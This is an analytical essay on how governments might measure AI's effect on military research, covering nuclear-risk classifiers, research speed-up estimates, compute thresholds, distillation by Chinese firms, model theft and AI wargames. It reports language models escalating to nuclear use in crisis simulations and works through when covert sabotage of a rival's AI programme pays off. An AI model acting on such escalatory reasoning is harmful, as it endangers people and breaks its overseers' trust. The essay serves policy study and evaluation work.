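Observed misuse is the most direct evidence, but it is the last to become available. It shows what attackers want and where they get stuck, but only if they use a monitored service and get caught. Few people attempt mass-casualty attacks in any year, so a year without known cases is weak evidence about the risk. State programmes are even harder to observe, because a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. In a post on its biology safeguards, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company first released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because a skilled attacker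 can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

### Why nuclear testing needs the government

A company can hire virologists to write a biology test, but the government has to supply any test of nuclear weapons knowledge because the answers are classified. A government expert who marks an answer wrong reveals something about the right one, so even wrong answers can be sensitive.

Anthropic's partner, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), therefore did the testing itself. In April 2024, its staff began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of such tests, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level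 low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it.

In August 2025 Anthropic described how it had used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. They tested it on invented prompts because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the government, which in turn could not share its secrets. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to its spokesperson in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

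If the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the weapons queries, and those misses made up all of the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong, then about 73 percent of the 300 prompts were weapons queries and roughly 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that labels all 80 correctly could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. In real use nearly every conversation is harmless, so even a 1 percent rate would produce far more false alarms than true detections. When the classifier ran on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic's example of a successful detection involved its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running.

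The announcement shows that a company and a weapons agency can build a safeguard without exchanging their secrets. It gives no figure for how much Claude could help a weapons designer, which an official estimating the spread of nuclear weapons would want. If the NNSA has such a figure, officials with clearances could use it, but independent scientists could not check it.

Politics can also interrupt the work. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026) reported the following week, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The dispute was unrelated to the quality of the nuclear-risk tests. A government that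 wants a continuous record of test results should build the testing capacity inside the NNSA and apply it to several companies' models.

### Evidence about the pace of research

A trial with beginners is of little use for assessing a state that already has weapons scientists. That state's rivals need to know how much faster those scientists can work with AI. The evidence again ranges from tests of a single skill to measures of a whole research programme.

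The best benchmarks compare models with skilled people on problems that neither has seen. For the September system card, Anthropic used a task that Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given to 57 people since 2018. Participants had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno had never published the data, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction. It worked for about two hours and used existing laboratory measurements.

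OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers used Claude Fable 5.2 to design three working electronic devices from scratch and to solve two open problems in the physics of black holes. For one of those problems, the model finished a calculation that physicists had given up on in 2003 because it was too laborious. These case reports show that AI can make such advances, but not how often, because companies publish successes and seldom report how many attempts failed. Making one procedure 79 times as efficient also does not make the surrounding project 79 times as fast.

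Controlled trials with scientists would measure something closer to *k*, but good ones are rare. In June 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. The pairs took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the speed-up is about 36-fold. However, nobody did the task without AI, so the 72.5-day figure is an informed guess.

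Two of the three pairs with a general biologist also beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the general biologists would do at least this well one time in five by chance. In a September test with a newer model and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better.

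The estimates of time saved are just as unstable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes results from November, when graders thought scientists would have needed 15 working days to match what teams did in 16 hours with the newest model. That is a factor of 7.5, far below June's 36, even though the model had presumably improved since June. The scientific problem, however, was different. No submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An official who used 36 or 7.5 as a value of *k* would be treating the speedup in writing a plan as the speedup for a whole research project.

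Measures of a whole research programme avoid that mistake. Mowshowitz also reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2. It matters because Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress as one sign of a dangerous threshold, beyond which it thinks AI could accelerate fields such as energy and weapons development enough to upset the balance of power. In September Anthropic said it had not seen a doubling. Mowshowitz argues that METR's estimate left the company no basis for ruling one out in November. He has a point, since the estimated range extends above 2. Even so, AI research takes place largely on computers, so it probably has a higher *k* than research on submarines or armour.

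### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula connects the speed of a single task to the speed of a whole project. Suppose a project takes one year. AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* years, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s* years. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

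With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so it is about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of work that AI speeds up (*p*) | Overall gain if *s* = 10 | Overall gain if *s* = 100 | Overall gain if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

With *s* = 10, AI has to speed up about 89 percent of the work to reach an overall gain of 5, the value that mattered in the submarine example, and all of the work to reach 10. By the same formula, if planning is a fifth of a project and nothing else changes, June's 36-fold gain in planning makes the whole project only 1.24 times as fast.

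By the same formula, if a research programme really is 1.9 times as fast, AI must have sped up at least 47 percent of the work, because even making a smaller share instantaneous would not be enough. Researchers could check METR's estimate against a record of how staff spend their time.

The formula's main weakness is probably its assumption that the amount of physical work stays the same. Researchers with better predictions could choose their experiments more carefully and run fewer. If AI also halves the time needed for experiments in the case with *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the project takes 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18 years. That is about 5.6 times as fast, compared with 5 times if all the other work were instantaneous but the experiments took as long as before. A laboratory that wants to estimate *k* for sensors should therefore measure how many prototypes people build before one works, as well as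 how quickly the model answers questions.

### Why mathematics does not transfer directly to sensors

In their Los Alamos paper, Generous and colleagues explain why some military problems suit AI unusually well. They imagine six mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. At $20,000 a month each, the team costs $1.44 million a year and might produce one promising idea in that year. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each idea would cost 30 cents, about one five-millionth of what the team's idea costs, so it would make sense to run the AI even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work.

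This depends on results being easy to check. A computer can test a factoring method in seconds, and it can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. That is why AI's advances in mathematics have been so quick and convincing, and why the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 could affect security without anyone building a device.

With a sensor or a new material, however, someone has to make it, measure it and find out whether it survives heat, salt water or vibration. If each test costs $10,000, a human idea costs about $1.45 million to produce and test, and an AI idea about $10,000. The AI's cost advantage shrinks from a factor of five million to a factor of about 145. If the workshop can test one sample a day, testing a thousand ideas takes almost three years.

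Mathematics can still help indirectly. Better algorithms pick out a faint signal from noise, and better simulations reduce the number of samples worth making. Generous and colleagues even count new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. That is plausible for software that a navy can test on old recordings, but the navy has to run tests at sea to learn whether the software works on a quieter submarine in different water.

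### The dispute over scientific acceleration

Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan warn that wrong theories can produce good predictions. Pruet and colleagues quote their fear that a field could be "stuck in an intellectual rut" while its forecasts keep improving. Other sceptics argue that more papers might not help, because scientists have become less productive as the number of papers has grown. They also point to basic weaknesses in the models.

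People who expect acceleration think AI will connect fields whose researchers do not talk to each other, recheck old results continuously and automate more of the cycle of hypothesis and experiment. On the first point, the Los Alamos paper cites a study in which Sourati and Evans found that researchers who each hold part of a discovery make it over 50 percent more slowly, on average, when they are connected only through several acquaintances. An AI system that has read the literature of every field might avoid much of that delay.

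Generous and colleagues also offer three comparisons with the old pace of progress:

- Accuracy in predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins rose from 14 to 32 percent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate it would have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, only in the 2070s.
- FourCastNet, a weather model, runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. Faster hardware alone would have taken until about 2045 to achieve this.
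- AI found nearly 400,000 new stable materials, while older methods had been finding about 2,500 a year. That is 160 years of discoveries.

These three successes are impressive, but the researchers picked them afterwards, and in each one a computer does the work. The 400,000 materials are predictions until somebody makes them. If making and testing a material is the slow part, the world does not yet have 160 years' worth of new armour or sensors. The comparisons are good evidence that *s* can be enormous for some tasks, but they provide little evidence about *p*.

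The sceptics' argument also matters less for some military purposes than for science in general, because a navy can use a submarine detector even if nobody understands why it works. The navy might lose its advantage as soon as the other side changed its submarines, though, since a system that has learned the sound of existing boats but not the underlying physics may fail on a new design. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern therefore matters more for a forecast for 2080 than for one for 2032.

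Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration gets stronger each day. They also admit that there are very few measurements and call for careful large-scale studies. Counting papers or discoveries would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect more of them. Other measurements could separate the two views:

| Measurement | What to expect if AI speeds science up | What to expect if the sceptics are right |
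|---|---|---|
| Time from a question to a result that another laboratory reproduces | Falls | Stays level or rises, even as papers multiply |
| Accuracy in conditions unlike the training data | Holds up | Drops sharply |
| Physical experiments for each working device | Fall | Stay level |
| Share of AI-assisted results that later prove wrong | No higher than for other results | Higher |

The US weapons laboratories would be a good place to collect such data, because they have the physical facilities and the secret problems that AI companies lack. Generous and colleagues propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", in which large numbers of AI agents would look for military breakthroughs and for weaknesses in American defences. They guess that rivals will soon produce and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week in this way, if they are not doing so already. That could be true only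 where checking a breakthrough takes almost no effort. Pruet is an author of both this paper and OpenAI's, so the prediction in both that AI will disrupt defence plans should not count as two independent opinions.

*These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, before Trump's order. Availability alone does not show how much faster anyone works, but a laboratory could measure this by staggering the introduction of a new model. If managers gave the model to a randomly chosen half of the research groups six months before the rest, they could compare how long each half took to produce working prototypes. Six months would be long enough for many materials tests, though not for most sensors. The laboratory would know how much of each project was physical work, so it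 could estimate *p* and *s* separately and give the Navy a value of *k* based on defence research instead of software.

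## Estimating computing needs, costs and the spread of capabilities

With a good value of *k*, the Navy could estimate how fast sensing research will go once somebody has the right model. It would also need to know which countries can afford to build and run that model, and how long the first country to get it will be the only one that has it. Those answers depend on computing power, money and trade secrets, and the AI companies hold most of the figures.

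### What outsiders have to guess

Outsiders often use a rule of thumb to estimate the computing behind a model. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. For several of the largest models an outsider has to guess both numbers, and the errors multiply. Someone who guesses three times too high on each gets 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is nine times too high.

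Outside estimates have been too high, at least for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, corrected them on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the article, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them with far fewer. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks may have had other companies in mind, but his figure is more than ten times too high for most of those Claude models.

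Willison (2025) records an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told the writer of an article in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

A company's computing bill covers more than its training runs, so people who infer the size of a run from the bill may overestimate it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Only 27 percent of that went on serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion covered free users, research and training, and research includes many experiments besides the final run. Inc. Russia, citing a draft share prospectus seen by Reuters, puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs for 2025 at $7.33 billion, against revenue of $4.6 billion.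 Investors needed these figures because Anthropic was about to sell shares, but defence planners had needed them for longer.

Kaplan's article also gave a rare view of unreleased models. Anthropic scores its models on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by November, scored 179.4. An internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An official who tested only public models in November would have used a weaker model than Anthropic's best from September.

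The companies are most secretive about algorithmic gains, which let them get the same ability from less computing. When METR studied the pace of AI research inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the outside researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One outside guess, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. If so, more than half of the progress would continue even if the size of training runs were frozen.

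### What this means for compute thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below that threshold, though a legislator who believed Sacks's figure would expect every leading model to exceed it by a wide margin. A company may still come under the laws because of one larger model, but the threshold no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

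Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, of which Anthropic is one. Kaplan's disclosure supports the company's own proposal, so regulators should ask to see the training records. Even an accurate threshold would go out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

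Smaller training runs are also easier to hide, which would matter for any treaty that limited them. If each accelerator (the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million such chips, so the cluster would be about 0.6 percent of the national stock. Even an inspector who could count every data centre from a satellite would not know which had done the training.

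In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a much lower capability score (137 compared with 149). A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

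Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Wiblin explains another approach in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. State officials there have recommended giving the state the power to cap how much computing a company devotes to having AI do AI research. The cap would apply to what chips are used for instead of the size of a run, but regulators could enforce it only with people inside the company who can see that use.

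Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A country's total computing power may still be a good measure of what it can do with a model, even though the size of one training run is a poor measure of the model's ability.

### Two measures of national computing power

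Pruet and colleagues propose two measures for comparing countries. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens, or some other useful output, from models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is running.

A simple estimate of the first is

National Inference Compute = accelerators × utilisation × tokens per second

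where utilisation is the share of accelerators doing useful work at any moment, and the last term is the output of one working accelerator. The two countries below are invented, although A has about as many accelerators as Pruet and colleagues estimate for the United States.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5 million | 1 million |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% |
| Tokens per second from each working accelerator | 1,000 | 800 |
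| National Inference Compute, in tokens per second | 2 billion | 400 million |
| Share the government can redirect after an order | 20% | 60% |
| Compute Mobilization Latency | 30 days | 2 days |
| Emergency output, in tokens per second | 400 million | 240 million |

Country A has five times country B's computing power. But A's accelerators belong to many private owners, and A has never rehearsed an emergency, so its government spends a month on contracts, security clearances and moving models onto classified networks. B planned all this in advance. In a crisis that lasts two weeks, B's armed forces get about 250 trillion tokens and A's get none. From day 30, A produces more tokens per second than B, but its total doesn't catch up until day 72.

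A would catch up on day 42 if it bought another five million accelerators and changed nothing else, but on day 22 if it instead cut the delay from 30 days to 10. Rehearsing the emergency would therefore help more than doubling the national stock of chips, and would presumably cost far less.

A government that ordered only its AI companies to help would also miss most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top laboratories together probably used less than half. Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing power is available, because companies rent so much of what they use. Anthropic, for example, rents some of Google's capacity, which Google DeepMind then cannot use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and the foreign owners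 could cut them off in a crisis. National Inference Compute should therefore have one value for peacetime and another for an emergency.

The laboratories know the utilisation and the tokens per second, both of which outsiders can easily get wrong. For example, if 60 percent of B's accelerators, or 600,000 chips, rent for an assumed $2.50 an hour each, the emergency would cost $36 million a day. But Claude Opus 5 costs customers $25 per million output tokens, according to the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, and at that price 240 million tokens a second would cost about $518 million a day. The company may be charging far more than its costs, or 800 tokens a second may be much too optimistic for such a capable model. To find out which, a defence ministry should ask the company that runs the model.

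Laboratories cannot measure the mobilisation delay by themselves, since most of it comes from law, contracts and security procedures. The government would have to run a drill, and the companies could help by working out what they can switch off. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a large share of its computing serves neither paying customers nor any urgent purpose, although a cluster set up for training may take time to convert.

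### How long a lead lasts

Computing power also affects how soon a rival catches up. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold their best models back, so ChinaTalk adds about two months. Anthropic's figures support such an adjustment, since its best internal model in November was well ahead of anything it had released.

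Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so seven to nine months is also a rough estimate of how long it takes before any government with enough accelerators can download a comparable model. The true gap may be longer, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and a model tuned this way will do worse on unfamiliar military problems than its scores suggest.

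Chinese companies have caught up this far with much less computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Based on the past relation between computing power and capability, it calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about 6.5 months of that gap. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, so distillation would help the Chinese companies about as much as quadrupling their computing power.

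In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The firms used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

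Billions of tokens are a small amount of training data, since ten billion would be 0.05 percent of the 20 trillion in the example above. Their value comes from what they contain, such as worked reasoning and long sequences of actions by a coding agent. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Outsiders overestimated the computing behind Claude, while anyone who took DeepSeek's figure as the full price of a competitive model underestimated what it takes to get one.

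The 6.5-month estimate is uncertain because the Institute for Progress had to calibrate it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments. It may also be out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But a coding agent still has to show the files it edits and the commands it runs, and a rival can check the resulting code by testing it. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. An American lead in coding agents may therefore be shorter than the average lead, which is unfortunate because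 these agents are the most useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI.

The recommended defences could also distort the government's own measurements. The agencies suggest that companies watch for accounts that run day and night and quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. A defence ministry that tests a model heavily through an ordinary account would look much like a distiller, so it could measure a weaker model without knowing it.

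A spy who stole a model's weights would end the lead at once. Suppose a lead would last nine months without theft, and the chance of theft is 3 percent each month. The lead would then average about eight months, but it would have a 24 percent chance of ending early. Officials should therefore plan for a sudden loss as well as for the average. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The thief would also need accelerators to run the stolen model. A country with a sixteenth of the computing power could run it at roughly a sixteenth of the volume.

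Rivals can also discover the same methods independently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index in November, between Fable 5.1 (174.6) and Fable 5.2. The comparison probably favours Claude, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. Two companies with similar resources can evidently stay close to each other. Poorer companies are less likely to keep up without copying. Anson Ho of Epoch, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better algorithms faster than those with many, because discovering them takes experiments.

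A short lead in AI can produce a longer lead in weapons science. Suppose one country gets a model that speeds up its research fivefold (*k* = 5) nine months before its rival does. In those nine months, it does 3.75 years of research at the old pace while the rival does 0.75, which puts it three years ahead. Once the rival has the model too, it can do those three years of work in about seven months. If the first country needs several years to manufacture and install a sensor, most of its lead will disappear before the sensor enters service. By contrast, an attacker can use a cyber weapon as soon as it works.

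### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

A country that is behind in AI may see more or less danger in a rival's lead depending on how AI improves, as well as on how long the lead is. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which one country leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or attack the leader's AI programme. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with resources, the weaker country has little reason to attack, since it can live with being somewhat behind. If AI's abilities jump at some point and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting becomes much more dangerous.

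The choice can be put into numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the leader's advantage proves decisive, and *L* the cost to the weaker country if it does. An attack costs *C* and succeeds in removing the danger with probability *a*. A country that waits expects to lose *qL*. A country that attacks pays *C* and still expects to lose (1 − *a*)*qL*, because the attack may fail. Attacking looks worthwhile when

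*a* × *q* × *L* > *C*

With *L* = 100, *C* = 30 and *a* = 0.5, the condition becomes 50*q* > 30, so the threshold is *q* = 0.6.

Suppose the weaker country believes that *q* is 0.2 if progress is gradual and 0.8 if it is abrupt, and that the two are equally likely. Its overall *q* is 0.5, so it waits. A laboratory then publishes convincing evidence about which is true. If progress is gradual, *q* falls to 0.2 and the country keeps waiting. If it is abrupt, *q* rises to 0.8 and an attack looks worthwhile. The evidence can therefore only make this country more likely to attack. But if the country had been 75 percent sure that progress was abrupt, its *q* would have been 0.65. It would already have been inclined to attack, and only evidence that progress was gradual could have held it back. The effect of publishing depends on what the weaker country already believes, and a laboratory would need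 a government's help to judge that.

Public evidence points to fast but fairly smooth progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that do not reason at length before answering improved by only 6 points a year, so one new method more than doubled the pace without causing a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

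Anthropic's internal models could give a different impression, because they gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, a rate of 42 points a year. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic's version of the index may not match Epoch's exactly. Still, a rival's intelligence service that saw only these three scores might conclude that the leader was moving further ahead. A steady index is also a poor guide to military advantage, which can appear suddenly, for example when a model starts to plan slightly further ahead than its opponent.

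Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations, and ordinary elsewhere. This could make the leader's advantage less likely to be decisive, but it could also give the weaker country a cheaper way to attack. The threshold for *q* is *C* divided by *aL*, so it changes with both the price of an attack and its chance of success:

| Assumption, with *L* = 100 | *C* | *a* | Threshold for *q* |
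|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The leader can rebuild its models elsewhere | 30 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Covert cyber sabotage, cheap but unreliable | 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Heavy retaliation | 60 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so in the second and fourth cases attacking never looks worthwhile. Sabotage is more worrying because it looks worthwhile at a much lower *q* than an open attack, even though it fails four times in five.

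Kaplan's disclosure also affects this calculation. If a company can train a leading model on a small part of the country's chips, bombing its largest data centre is less likely to stop it. This lowers *a*, which is stabilising. But small training runs are also hard to monitor, so a weaker country may suspect that the leader is hiding a breakthrough, which raises *q*. A laboratory cannot say which effect will be stronger.

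The model allows only one decision, whereas real governments can wait for more evidence, bargain or threaten. It also leaves out the possibility that the leader expects an attack and strikes first. It treats success as permanent, though an attack on data centres might only delay the leader by a year. If a successful attack removed only half the expected loss, the threshold in the original example would double from 0.6 to 1.2, and the attack would no longer make sense. Between nuclear powers, *C* could include a nuclear war, which would raise it far above 30 on any sensible scale and rule out most attacks by governments that thought about it clearly.

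The model also leaves out the weaker country's chance to catch up by copying. A government that expects to have a similar AI system in seven months has less to fear from the leader, and less reason to attack, than one that expects to wait 13 months. Better protection against distillation and theft prolongs the leader's advantage, but it also raises *q* for the country behind.

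## Testing AI in planning, crises and the uncovering of secrets

A lead in AI could be decisive even without a new weapon if it let one side plan further ahead than its rival or work out what the rival was hiding. A laboratory can test for these abilities, but the tests are harder to score than a chemistry exam because the results depend on an opponent who adapts.

### Planning depth and traps

Pruet and colleagues describe a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably judge, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. The horizon matters because of what they call traps, in which a move looks good until the planner looks enough steps ahead. Their classic example is reorganising a supply line.

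Imagine an army that supplies its front by a slow mountain road. A faster road crosses a single bridge, which the enemy has left standing. The commander is thinking of moving every truck and depot to the faster road.

| Step | What happens | How the plan looks to a planner who stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliveries rise from 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes a day | Good |
| 2 | The enemy pulls back | Better |
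| 3 | The commander sends more troops forward, who need 1,400 tonnes a day | Better still |
| 4 | The enemy destroys the bridge, but the mountain road is still there | Risky but acceptable |
| 5 | Moving the trucks and depots back takes ten days, and the troops have supplies for four | Disastrous |

A planner who looks four steps ahead makes the same mistake as one who looks one step ahead, but a planner who looks five steps ahead makes the opposite decision. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect military options to change in jumps, even if planning ability improves smoothly.

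Each extra step a planner looks ahead takes much more computing power. If every step offers ten options, an exhaustive search of five steps covers 100,000 sequences and a search of six covers a million, so ten times the computing power adds only one step. For a planner with good enough judgment to consider only three options at each step, the same increase would add about two. Those extra steps could be worth nothing or a great deal, depending on how many steps ahead the traps lie.

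Looking further ahead also requires accuracy. If a planner judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right only 77 percent of the time. If "reliable" means getting every step right at least nine times in ten, the planner can reliably look two steps ahead at 95 percent accuracy, five at 98 percent and ten at 99 percent. A gain of one percentage point, from 98 to 99 percent, therefore doubles how far ahead it can reliably look.

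To measure reliable depth, a laboratory could build simulated campaigns containing traps of known depth. Each trap would need to be paired with a situation that looks the same but in which the tempting move is good, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by refusing every tempting move. The testers would raise the depth one step at a time and give the model a minute, ten minutes or an hour to decide. They would then repeat the test with a tenth of the reports the model receives falsified. Ten depths, three time limits and two levels of deception make 60 conditions. With 100 pairs in each, the margin of error on a 90 percent score would be about six percentage points. A model could work through all 6,000 pairs, while human staff officers could attempt enough of them for a comparison at a few depths.

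Random false reports test a model less severely than a real enemy would, because an enemy falsifies the reports that matter most. A second team should therefore study how the model plans and then choose which reports to corrupt. Even a model that avoids nine traps in ten may not be good enough. Pruet and colleagues point out that a trap can bring a large gain if it works and only a moderate loss if the opponent declines it. If the gain is 100 and the loss is 10, setting the trap is worthwhile whenever the opponent falls for it more than one time in eleven, and this model would fall for it one time in ten.

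### What the wargames found

Most crisis studies have put a language model in the place of a national leader. In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalations as sudden and following no reliable pattern.

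*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with human experts, which such studies usually don't do. The largest recent studies are one by Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, and a tournament in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Both use much newer models but have no human players.

| | Lamparth and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
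|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Scenario | US-China crisis near Taiwan, in two moves | Crises between two nuclear superpowers, up to 40 turns | 151 separate questions on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation |
| Runs | 80 simulated games for each set-up | 21 games, 329 turns | 380,560 answers, with each prompt asked five times |
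| Human comparison | 214 experts in 48 teams | None | None |
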